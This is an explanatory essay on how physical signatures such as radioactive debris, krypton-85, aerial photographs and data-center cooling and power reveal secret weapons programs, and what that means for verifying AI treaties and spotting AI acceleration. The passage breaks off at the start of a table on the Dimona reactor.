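# Physical signatures of secret weapons programs and the faint traces of AI acceleration

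## What a physical signature is and how AI progress is measured

A physical signature is a material effect of an activity, such as debris, heat, a building or a shipment, that an outsider can detect and tie to that activity. Since the 1940s, governments have used these signatures to look for other governments' hidden weapons programs, with mixed success. More recently, people have applied the same approach to artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems are produced in very large data centers, and anyone drafting a treaty on AI has to know what an outsider could check.

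On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a filter paper, without having to enter Soviet airspace. Within three weeks, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb (Burr, 2009).

Suppose an AI company's data center appears in satellite images and planning files. The company's researchers begin to hand much of their work to AI systems, which is called AI research automation, and better training methods start to arrive twice as fast. This rise in the rate of AI progress is called AI acceleration. The data center still uses the same chips, which were already running day and night, and its roof, cooling plant and power line look the same as they did the year before.

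### Four tests of a good signature

American intelligence agencies have a discipline for this kind of evidence, called measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *MASINT Primer* (2022) defines a signature as "a unique set of characteristics that differentiate one item or event from another". Vibration, sound, heat, radiation and residues in air or water can all serve as signatures. In practice, signatures are not always unique, and some are better than others. A good one meets four criteria: the program cannot run without producing it, few innocent activities produce it, it travels beyond the owner's control, and it is hard to suppress.

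A signature is necessary when physics or chemistry requires it. An atomic bomb that explodes in the open air always produces radioactive fission products. The chips in a data center turn practically all their electricity into heat, so a site that draws 10 megawatts must get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. Guards at the gate are a much weaker clue because the owner can remove them.

Small facilities usually have more innocent look-alikes than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows this for data centers by comparing the cooling equipment used at different sizes. A 10-megawatt site, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the facility itself fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside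 such a small building looks odd from above. At 1 megawatt, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts, everything fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units of a kind that 43% of US commercial buildings have. Electricity records are ambiguous even for large sites, because a load that hardly falls at night is typical of data centers but also of cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

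The effect must also reach a place where outsiders can detect it. Debris from the Soviet test drifted over an ocean where American planes could fly freely. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for the tools a state uses to monitor another remotely without its cooperation, including satellites, air sampling and signals interception. Satellites can detect cooling towers and the transmission lines that feed a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a site uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but the state below can close its airspace, and electricity records stay with the utility unless someone hands them over.

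ODNI's primer presents physical measurement as difficult to deceive. Yet *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a review article, found no robust system in use for detecting covert nuclear work through its traces in the environment. It attributed this to high costs, the limits of detectors, and simple countermeasures. Both can be right, because faking the isotopes in a sample is hard, but trapping an emission before it leaves the building may not be.

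The owner of a large data center could bury its power line, although according to the treaty proposal it is unlikely that any large site runs on buried lines today. A more promising way to avoid detection is to split the work among many sites, each too small for its cooling to reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that AI development spread over smaller clusters is increasingly successful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that groups of around 5,000 chips could together do the work of one large site. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret buildings.

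### False alarms and missed detections

In a false alarm an observer takes an innocent event for the secret one. In a missed detection the secret event passes for background. The setting of the instrument trades one error against the other, and the American network of 1949 had felt both sides of that trade. It had raised 111 alerts before the real one. According to Northrup and Rock, in an account for the CIA's in-house journal, these came from nothing more significant than volcanoes, earthquakes or ordinary variation in radioactivity. Even so, in August the operators halved the alert level for aircraft filters, from 100 counts a minute to 50. The first paper from the September flight read 85. (A second paper from the same plane read 153, so the old setting would probably have caught the test too.)

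A method's detection threshold is the smallest size or output at which it still finds the activity. For satellite images of data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10 megawatts. They rely on an image classifier that found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses by one program are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies*, a 2014 report by a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, raised the same concern about nuclear monitoring, warning of covert tests below detection thresholds and of new technologies with "at best ambiguous signatures".

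When the target is rare, even a method with a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose ten secret sites stand among a million ordinary buildings, and a method flags 90% of the secret sites and 1% of the rest. It correctly flags nine secret sites and wrongly flags about 10,000 ordinary buildings. In general, the odds that a flagged building is a secret site equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two flagging rates. Here the ratio is 90 and the starting odds are one in 100,000, so the result is still below one in a thousand. If a second method with the same ratio and unrelated errors also flags the building, the odds rise to about one in twelve. This is why analysts often combine pictures with power records, purchases and informants.

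### Existence, purpose and pace

An observer may want to know whether a program exists, what it is for, or how fast it is progressing. Strong evidence on one of these questions can be useless for another.

A physical signature can show that something exists without showing what it is for. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) discusses Chinese missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and outside observers cannot always tell which one a missile carries. Similarly, a cooling tower is good evidence of heat but weak evidence of what the chips are computing.

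A program's pace can stay hidden even when its existence and purpose are known. By 1949 American analysts had no doubt that the Soviet Union had a bomb project, but they put the most probable date of its first test in mid-1953, nearly four years too late. A change of pace is visible from outside only if going faster takes more of something physical, such as ore, reactors or factory space. Whether outsiders could detect faster AI progress therefore depends largely on what inputs that progress requires.

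### Chips, training and effective compute

The AI systems at issue, usually called models, are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. Computers feed the model a very large amount of text or other data and adjust the numbers in small steps to improve its output. Inference is running the trained model, whether for customers or for the laboratory's own work. Laboratories also need experiment compute, the computation they use to test research ideas, often on small models, before applying them in a final training run. These activities can share the same chips, which are specialised processors that perform many multiplications at once. An operator can often switch a chip from serving customers to running experiments without making any physical change to the building.

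Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is, for instance, a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at two fifths of that speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

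A fixed limit of this kind goes out of date, because researchers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of physical compute yields, where physical compute means the computation that the installed chips can perform, whatever software they run. Efficiency rises when someone finds a better design for the model, or a better balance between the size of the model and the quantity of data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Multiplying the two quantities gives the usual measure of what a laboratory has to work with:

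effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If a site gains no chips, its effective compute still grows as fast as its algorithmic efficiency. If that efficiency doubled every four months instead of every eight, effective compute would grow 64-fold over two years instead of eightfold.

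Only physical compute is made of concrete and metal. It has suppliers, a delivery date and a power line, and it gives off a plume of warm air. Algorithmic efficiency lies in code, training recipes and what the researchers know, and the files that record an important improvement can fit on a memory stick.

The equation simplifies how AI progress works, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists several ways in which it misleads. An innovation may cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and a factor of ten for a huge one. Progress may also be faster at reducing the compute that existing capabilities require than at producing new ones, and a single efficiency figure doesn't separate the two. Some computing steps also have to run in sequence, however many chips are available.

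Measurements support the worry about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain it credits to better hardware over ten years. In the paper's extrapolation to 2023 budgets of around 10^22 FLOP, the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 352-fold gain by itself. The earlier estimate of a halving every eight months corresponds to a gain of about 22,000-fold over the decade, regardless of scale. The dispute matters for detection because an outsider cannot see algorithmic efficiency, and even an insider with every log file gets an answer that depends on the size of the training run measured. *GATE* still uses the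 concept, partly because major AI laboratories use it in their planning, and it is good enough for reasoning about what is visible from outside.

### A hidden data center and hidden progress in a known one

Each factor in the equation can be kept secret. A hidden data center is physical compute that outsiders do not know about. Hidden progress is an undisclosed rise in algorithmic efficiency at a known site. Scher and Thiergart treat finding AI chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate goals.

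Nuclear inspectors similarly distinguish undeclared sites from undeclared activity at declared ones. The Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's advisory body on technology, concluded in 1995 that environmental sampling could greatly improve the detection of undeclared activity at known sites and significantly improve the chances of finding unknown ones. Knowing a site's location helps because illicit processing releases characteristic substances, and inspectors know where to sample for them.

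For AI, the advantage largely disappears. A large hidden data center still has to draw power and shed heat, and it does reasonably well on all four tests, but a better training method leaves no comparable trace. The likeliest physical trace is indirect, because a laboratory that tests more ideas may want more compute for experiments and might build more capacity. But it could also use chips that had been serving customers, or get more out of each experiment, without increasing its total compute. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measures like power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the observer, although temporary access to the code would help. Even if observers correctly identified the work as experiments, they would not know from that how good the results were.

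The owner of a known data center has often announced its existence and purpose. The remaining question is how fast the work there is progressing, and it is the central one for anyone who wants to know whether AI research is speeding up out of public view.

Hidden algorithmic progress also makes data centers easier to hide. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same capability takes half as much physical compute. If it doubles every eight months, a training run that occupies 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need 1,250 in two years to get the same result in the same time. Those would draw a little over 1 megawatt, well below the size at which the satellite classifier stopped finding data centers.

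## Air sampling and the first Soviet nuclear test, 1942–1949

In the spring of 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist then in military service, searched recent American, British and German physics journals for work on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, and found none. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, and Flyorov concluded that those who used to publish on it were now working in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). He had a personal reason to notice the silence, because no American had responded to his 1940 discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits by itself. Igor Golovin, who later worked on the Soviet bomb, recalled that this lack of response helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were building one, according to a passage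 from Herbert York's *The Advisers* quoted by JF Ptak Science Books.

Part of the silence was public knowledge. A wartime item in TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that *The Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. But other learned journals were shrinking too, so a missing article was weak evidence of any particular project. Flyorov drew the same conclusion about Germany, where the bomb program had largely stalled. He could not tell from an absence of papers, a trace that AI laboratories can also leave, whether a project was advancing quickly or making little progress.

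His letter may not have mattered much. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly set up a bomb program in response, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A Wilson Center note attributes the small program Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports on British and American work.

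### The search for German reactors

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, wanted more direct evidence than missing papers, so he asked the physicist Luis Alvarez for a way to detect German nuclear reactors from the air. A reactor splits uranium and converts some of the rest into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The splitting also produces xenon-133, a radioactive gas that reacts with almost nothing, so it escapes easily. Half of it decays every five days, which keeps it from building up in the atmosphere, so any xenon-133 near a suspected site must have been made recently.

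Alvarez designed a charcoal filter that fitted in the nose of an A-26 bomber. In the autumn of 1944, three of these planes flew a few hundred feet above three areas where analysts suspected a reactor, according to Aviation Trivia (2009), a blog that summarises Jeffrey Richelson's history *Spying on the Bomb*. They found no xenon. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Luis Alvarez and the Manhattan Project* explains that there was no working program to detect.

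Groves could not have known from the empty filters alone that Germany had no reactors. The filters could also have been empty because a reactor was small, the planes flew in the wrong place, or the instruments didn't work well enough. After the war, the Air Force flew similar missions near the American plants at Hanford, Washington, and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and could detect their releases only at close range, as IFLScience's *The Green Run* describes. The flights over Germany therefore ruled out, at most, a fairly large reactor close to the flight path.

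### Building a detection system after the war

A bomb test releases far more radioactivity than a reactor's chimney, and all at once. In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, then head of the Central Intelligence Group (the forerunner of the CIA), asked Groves what instruments could detect a foreign test. Northrup and Rock report that Groves did not reply until the end of December, and that he thought detection was feasible but the instruments needed development.

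The most persistent advocate of monitoring was Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker who joined the new Atomic Energy Commission in 1947. He asked James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who was watching for a Soviet test. In the version given by Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Forrestal answered, "Hell! We must be doing it!", but found after a few phone calls that nobody was. Strauss pointed out that if the Commission had to buy its own planes, Congress would learn of the gap when it saw the bill. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, gave the task to the air force, which created a secret office called AFOAT-1. According to CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, early results from tracing the German scientists whom the Soviets recruited also encouraged the air force to start monitoring two years before anyone expected a test.

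Many of the best-qualified people thought the plan would fail. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired a panel in December 1947 that expressed "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques existed even potentially. "This program is nonsense," he said of the attempt to collect debris from a thousand miles away. He thought a bomb that exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch. Such a test would also not shake the ground much, and its sound would fade within a few hundred miles.

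Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a young company called Tracerlab, attended an Air Force meeting on the question in March 1948 and spent most of the following night doing calculations. He concluded that the vaporised bomb would condense as it cooled, forming particles large enough for a filter to catch, even after an explosion at altitude. Edward Teller, a leading bomb theorist, and Roderick Spence of Los Alamos found the calculation promising, but it had yet to be tested.

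Operation Sandstone, a series of American bomb tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, began a few weeks later. Its main purpose was to try out new bomb designs, and the detection teams worked alongside. Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, describes what they tried:

- Seismometers, which measure shaking of the ground, missed the largest explosion (49 kilotons, or the equivalent of 49,000 tons of TNT) at distances beyond 800 kilometres. Ellis Johnson, who directed the trials, put the chance of telling a major explosion from an earthquake at about even.
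- Acoustic sensors picked up the same explosion at 2,700 kilometres, but an 18-kiloton one at only 1,600.
- Two teams pointed telescopes at the moon in case it reflected the flash.
- Aircraft flew 466 sampling missions with filters, and one squadron collected debris near the Azores, about halfway around the world.

Under the microscope, some of the debris consisted of tiny, perfect metal spheres, as Henriques had predicted. But the trial conditions were favourable, because the crews knew when and where the bombs would explode.

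### Rainwater and gamma rays

The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) developed a cheaper method that did not need aircraft. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who worked on it, describe the method in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. Their most sensitive instrument was a bundle of seven steel tubes that registered gamma rays, the penetrating radiation that many fission products emit. Cosmic rays also set off the tubes, but they often passed through two at once, so the team wired the bundle to ignore simultaneous signals. About 75 units were running before Sandstone, some of them in physicists' homes, including a 400-pound unit that a Caltech professor kept in his attic.

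Early in 1948 the team noticed that the radiation count on the laboratory's roof rose whenever it rained, because rain washes radioactive particles out of the air. To get the particles out of the water, NRL's chemists borrowed a method from Washington's reservoir, where operators added aluminium sulphate to form clumps that dragged silt to the bottom. In June 1948 Luther Lockhart tried this in the Virgin Islands, where people drank rainwater from concrete cisterns. He reduced 2,500 gallons to five gallons of sludge, which contained yttrium-91, cerium-141 and cerium-144 in the proportions expected from the Sandstone tests.

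A month later his colleague Jack Kane treated pond water from Kodiak, in Alaska, and from Shemya, at the end of the Aleutian chain. He found no fission products, so the team concluded that the Soviet Union had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years. This negative result deserved more trust than the one over Germany, because the same method had just detected a test thousands of kilometres away.

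By April 1949 NRL had clean aluminium roofs of about 93 square metres at Kodiak and in Washington, each draining into a tank. The laboratory asked for $80,000 to build a network of such stations, while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million to fly filters on B-29s. Air Force critics objected that the navy's method depended on rain falling in the right place. (It always did when the team needed it, as things turned out.)

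AFOAT-1 also had trouble getting money. It requested $30 million for research in the 1949 budget year, and the Defense Department's Research and Development Board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. A committee under Oppenheimer approved work on debris and on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, but considered acoustic methods too unpromising to fund further. In September 1949 a review panel recommended cutting the budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed, and by 16 September the Board had ordered a stop to further spending. But AFOAT-1 already had fresh fission products in its laboratories, and it persuaded the Board's chairman to reverse the order.

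### September 1949, step by step

The crew of the weather plane that left Misawa, Japan, on 3 September did not know what the filters were for. Every three hours, at about 18,000 feet, they had to depressurise the aircraft and put in a new sheet of filter paper. Two of those sheets set off Alert 112 after the plane landed at Eielson, Alaska. Most earlier alerts had natural causes, but B-29s still contaminated from flights near the Eniwetok tests had also caused confusion.

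The technicians therefore measured the first sheet repeatedly to identify the kind of radioactivity, and staff in Washington plotted how fast the count fell. Dust carrying the decay products of natural radon gas loses most of its radioactivity within hours or a few days, but this sample did not. The decay looked increasingly like that of fresh fission products. The staff still found it hard to believe that the source was a bomb, because a chart left over from Friday's briefing showed the first Soviet test as years away.

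AFOAT-1 did not know whether the plane had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud, so it sent more planes on Sunday and Monday of Labor Day weekend. On Monday a flight from Guam brought back a filter that measured about 1,000 counts a minute. From 3 to 16 September the Air Force flew 92 special missions, between Guam and the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. These flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, of which 167 exceeded 1,000 counts a minute.

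Meanwhile, the first filters took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California. Chemists there dissolved the filter paper and separated the elements, since a Geiger counter alone cannot identify which atoms are decaying. At 3:30 on the morning of 7 September, Tracerlab telephoned Washington to report barium and cerium, and before nine it called again to report molybdenum. All three are typical fission products. Tracerlab also found neptunium-239, which forms when neutrons strike ordinary uranium. To interpret the amount, the company needed a comparison sample. None existed, so Los Alamos irradiated one over the following weekend. The comparison helped the analysts conclude that the device was a plutonium bomb with a shell of ordinary uranium, like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

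On 10 September the Americans told the British that the cloud would soon pass north of Scotland. Burr notes that Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed it. Britain made extra flights, which collected up to 20 times as much radioactivity as the British had collected from any of the Sandstone tests. In Alaska, the navy's rainwater samples gave tens of thousands of counts a minute. When the Air Force sent NRL a filter with only a few counts a minute, the chemists put it aside because they had much better material from the roof.

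### How fission products give a date

Each radioactive isotope decays at a fixed rate, so the amount that remains depends on how long ago it formed. But because a filter catches an unknown fraction of the debris, the analyst cannot tell how much of any isotope there was at the start. Analysts therefore compare two isotopes from the same sample. If the filter caught both equally well, the unknown fraction cancels out of their ratio.

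Take molybdenum-99, with a half-life of 2.75 days, and barium-140, with a half-life of 12.75 days. If R₀ is the ratio of their radioactivity just after the explosion and R is the ratio on the day of measurement, the age t is

t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life. For molybdenum-99 λ is 0.252 a day, and for barium-140 it is 0.054. The difference is 0.198, which means that the ratio halves about every 3.5 days.

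In fresh plutonium debris, molybdenum-99 is roughly 5.3 times as radioactive as barium-140, and this ratio halves about every 3.5 days. If a laboratory measures a ratio of 0.66 at noon on 8 September, the ratio has halved three times, to an eighth of its starting value. The debris is therefore about 10.5 days old, which dates the explosion to around midnight at the start of 29 August.

A second pair of isotopes provides a check. In bomb debris all the pairs should give the same date, because all the fission happened within an instant. A reactor produces its fission products over months, so different pairs give different dates. If one had run steadily for 200 days and then leaked, molybdenum and barium would give an age of about eight days, while barium-140 and cerium-144 would give about six weeks. This disagreement lets a chemist distinguish a reactor accident from a bomb. By 14 September,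 according to John Manley of Los Alamos, 95% of the experts analysing the data had accepted that the debris came from a bomb.

The method is less exact than the formula suggests. In the example, a 10% error in the measured ratio moves the date by about half a day. *Invention & Technology* credits Tracerlab with placing the explosion within an hour of the true time. To do that reliably with this pair of isotopes, Tracerlab would have needed to know both ratios to better than 1%, so luck probably played a part. The official statements were more cautious. AFOAT-1 gave a range of 27 to 30 August, Vandenberg wrote 26 to 29 August, and NRL said only that the fission had probably not happened before 24 August. The bomb had exploded on 29 August at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

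### The panel and the announcement

A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, reviewed the evidence from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the navy and the British. Oppenheimer was a member. The panel accepted that the debris was consistent with an atomic bomb, and Vandenberg passed the conclusion to the Secretary of Defense on 22 September.

Officials met the next day to settle the wording and timing of a statement. Some wanted to wait a few days for a more complete chemical analysis. Then they learned by telephone that a rumour of the test was already on the news wires and would be published within an hour. Truman issued the statement at once. He told the public that the United States had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union, but did not explain how it had found out.

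The debris had given the analysts only a vague idea of where the test took place. They had traced the cloud backward along the winds, but the Soviet Union did not share its weather data, so for much of the route they used theoretical winds that could be wrong by 25%. Their search area ran from 35 to 170 degrees east, most of the width of the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer's committee had declined to fund acoustic detection further, and a first check of the acoustic records had found nothing, but a later check found weak signals at two stations. These put the site within about 100 miles and the time within about ten minutes, and gave a yield of around 20 kilotons.

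### What debris misses

Debris from an atmospheric test meets all four criteria for a good signature, including the last, that it be hard to suppress. The Soviets soon learned from Kim Philby, their agent at the British embassy in Washington, how the Americans had detected their test. Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, points out that they still could not hide their later atmospheric tests. Avoiding this kind of detection required testing underground, as both countries did after the test-ban treaty of 1963.

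The main weakness of air sampling is that it detects a program late. When the filters picked up the first debris, the Soviet program was more than six years old and its first reactor had been running since December 1946. None of that earlier work had left anything on a filter in Alaska. Analysts also could not tell from the debris how many more bombs there were. Pais repeats Golovin's story that in 1949 the project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, brought the plutonium for the first bomb to the Kremlin, and Stalin asked how many more charges he had made. There were none, and there was no spare plutonium. Yet in October 1949 an Air Force study assumed that the Soviets could already bomb the American Northwest with atomic weapons. By Burr's account, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951.

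### Krypton-85 and the rate of plutonium production

To estimate the Soviet stockpile, analysts needed evidence of plutonium production rather than of explosions. In October 1949, officials from the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and other bodies met at Hanford to plan a deliberate release of radioactive material, later known as the Green Run, to practise detecting a plutonium plant. However, material that decays within days mostly disappears before it crosses a continent.

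Krypton-85 lasts much longer, with a half-life of 10.7 years. It forms in a reactor as uranium splits, and most of it stays inside the fuel. To extract the plutonium, a plant has to dissolve that fuel in acid, which releases the krypton into the air. A Hanford report, *Feasibility survey* (1950), stated that the amount of krypton-85 is directly proportional to the amount of plutonium, and that air samples taken far away could reveal it.

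The gas accumulates in the atmosphere, losing only about 6% a year to decay. Turkevich, Winsberg and colleagues (1997) report in *The radioactivity of atmospheric krypton in 1949–1950* that a litre of krypton taken from the air had fewer than five radioactive decays a minute in the mid-1940s and about 100 by the late 1940s. Hanford's own production contributed to that rise.

By 1951 AFOAT-1 was using krypton-85 to estimate Soviet plutonium output. It measured the total in the atmosphere, subtracted what the United States and its allies had released, and attributed the remainder to the Soviet Union. Subtraction makes the relative error larger. If the total is 100 units and the known releases are 70, each uncertain by 5, the remainder is 30 with an uncertainty of about 7, or nearly a quarter. In 1951 nobody knew well how krypton spread through the atmosphere, which added to the uncertainty.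 The Americans could exchange release figures with Britain and Canada, but France's program later complicated the calculation.

To improve estimates of the Soviet stockpile, the Air Force collected gas on high-altitude flights that it passed off as weather research, and in 1965 it planned to sample the air from a base in Argentina. It also had a refrigerator-sized device that could run inside an American embassy without the host government's consent. The CIA has withheld its stockpile estimates, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the method was.

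Even a rough figure was valuable, because krypton-85 indicates how fast a country is producing plutonium. A country that doubles its plutonium production roughly doubles the krypton it releases, unless it captures the gas. The title of the Hanford report, *Krypton removal at Hanford*, shows that American engineers had considered doing so. A plant releases krypton-85 only once it begins to dissolve fuel, so krypton measurements would have missed the first years of the Soviet program. They would also have missed the production of uranium-235, the other route to a bomb, because a plant that separates it from ordinary uranium does not split atoms and releases no krypton-85. The second Soviet test, in September 1951, used uranium-235, which AFOAT-1's preliminary analysis of the debris overlooked.

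## Aerial photography, human sources and the discovery of Dimona, 1955–1969

Years before a plutonium program releases any krypton-85, its builders have to dig a large hole, pour concrete and bring in power, usually in the open. Aerial photographs can therefore reveal a program long before air sampling can. Israel's reactor near the desert town of Dimona shows that this head start may help little. American planes apparently photographed the site in 1958, within months of the first digging, but the American government did not formally identify it until December 1960.

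### What the cameras could resolve

The CIA began flying the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet bloc in 1956. It flew at about 20 kilometres, too high for the fighters of the day to reach, and its best camera could separate objects about 0.75 metres apart on the ground. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, flew its first successful mission in August 1960 and covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. But its early pictures had a resolution of only about 12 metres, which didn't improve to about 2 metres until the late 1960s.

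A U-2 photograph would have about 27 distinguishable points across a building 20 metres wide, and an early CORONA photograph would have fewer than two. The satellite image could show that something new had appeared in a desert, but not whether it had a dome.

Photo interpreters looked for a few features. A reactor needs a deep excavation and a heavy containment building, with a tall exhaust stack if air cools the core, or often cooling towers if water does. A gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers, needed buildings hundreds of metres long and high-capacity power lines. A test site is mostly empty ground with a tower, instrument bunkers and roads. Fences and guard posts help less, because ammunition depots have them too. A plant under construction gives off no heat or steam, so the earliest photographs contain the least information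 about its purpose.

### From the decision to the digging

David Ben-Gurion returned to power in 1955 and soon ordered a secret study of whether Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how Peres looked for a foreign supplier.

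Israel first approached the United States, asking in 1956 for help with a 10-megawatt reactor and 10 tons of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that a reactor able to make plutonium would require stricter controls, and Israel dropped the request. In March 1958 it signed a contract for a 1-megawatt American research reactor at Soreq. That reactor later gave the larger project at Dimona some cover.

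France was more willing, and in September 1956 it agreed in principle to sell Israel a small research reactor. The Suez campaign that autumn brought the two governments closer, and in October 1957 Peres signed for a large plutonium-producing reactor instead. (Cohen and Burr give both the 3rd and the 30th as the date.) Digging began early in 1958, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. In February 1959 Norway agreed to supply 20 tons of heavy water, which went to Israel directly from Britain.

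### The U-2 photographs of 1958

Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, later recalled that U-2s photographed the excavation in early or mid-1958 and that the interpreters judged it a "probable" nuclear site. In his account, the centre's director, Arthur Lundahl, showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Neither reacted, and Brugioni and Lundahl got the impression that Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb.

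In a more familiar version, the planes photographed the construction in 1958 but nobody recognised it as nuclear for another two years. Brugioni's account instead has the interpreters recognising the site and their superiors doing nothing. Cohen and Burr do not settle the matter, because no released government record confirms what the pictures showed or who received them. The official post-mortem of January 1961 does not mention the U-2, but this is weak evidence against Brugioni, since the report was written for a fairly low level of secrecy and would probably have left the flights out anyway.

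The date is a reason for some caution, because digging had only just begun and a photograph could have shown little beyond earthworks, roads and perhaps a fence. Calling this a probable nuclear site would have required other information, such as the rumours of French help already in the newspapers.

### The contractor's tip and the cover stories

The earliest American document known to mention the project came from a conversation in late July 1960. D. Anderson, an employee of American Machine and Foundry, the company that had installed the Soreq reactor, told diplomats in Tel Aviv that the French were building a reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from Daniel Kimhi, the director of an Israeli oil company. Anderson understood that the work had started about two years earlier and would take two more.

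Anderson was right that there was a reactor and that the French were involved, but he wrongly described it as a gas-cooled power station that would generate 60 megawatts of electricity. Because of this mistake, an American representative in Paris asked the French atomic energy commission about a power reactor, and an official flatly denied that the commission was helping to build one. Cohen and Burr point out that this denial was technically true.

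The embassy reported Anderson's tip to Washington on 2 August. In October the CIA's technical questions went out to the embassies, marked routine priority. Meanwhile, Americans who asked Israelis about the large construction site in the Negev desert heard several different explanations. On a helicopter tour, Addy Cohen of the finance ministry told Ambassador Ogden Reid that it was a textile plant. Avner Cohen and William Burr date this flight to September 1960, but an embassy telegram from that December reports the same answer on a flight in February. On other occasions, officials mentioned metallurgical research, a meteorological installation and work for a new university. One senior official, Eliezer Preminger, said it was a military installation.

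In December 1960 Cohen told the Americans that the textile plant "was our story at the time". In 2015, aged 87, he said that the question had caught him unprepared and he had made the story up. There was a real textile plant near Dimona, designed by a relative of his wife.

The cover story was weak because anyone could see the construction. After the news broke, JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960) called the charge of deception ridiculous and reported that buses full of construction workers left Beersheba for the reactor every morning. That defence addresses only the building's existence, while the Israelis were hiding its purpose.

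Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, visited Israel in November 1960 as a guest of its atomic energy commission. His hosts called the Dimona site an agricultural experiment station, but he noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects could employ. Somebody at the Weizmann Institute also mentioned, to his guide's distress, that one laboratory expected to work with grams of plutonium and with polonium, an element used in the triggers of early atomic bombs. Gomberg told officials in Washington what he had learned on 1 December. On 8 December the US intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement that Israel was building a reactor complex and that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose".

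### How analysts read the site

By then American and British military attachés had photographed the site from the ground. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), dated a day after the joint estimate, shows how much remained uncertain despite these and other sources. The site had two construction areas about 450 metres apart. In one, workers had begun a domed containment building, while the other was much further along and contained a tall cylinder.

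The analysts called the cylinder "the critical item". If it was an unfinished exhaust stack, a large air-cooled reactor, like the one that made plutonium for France at Marcoule, very probably stood beside it and could be running by mid-1961. If it was a water tank, the main reactor would be under the dome and would start later. The analysts listed four possibilities.

| Possible reactor | Heat output | Expected start | Plutonium per year |
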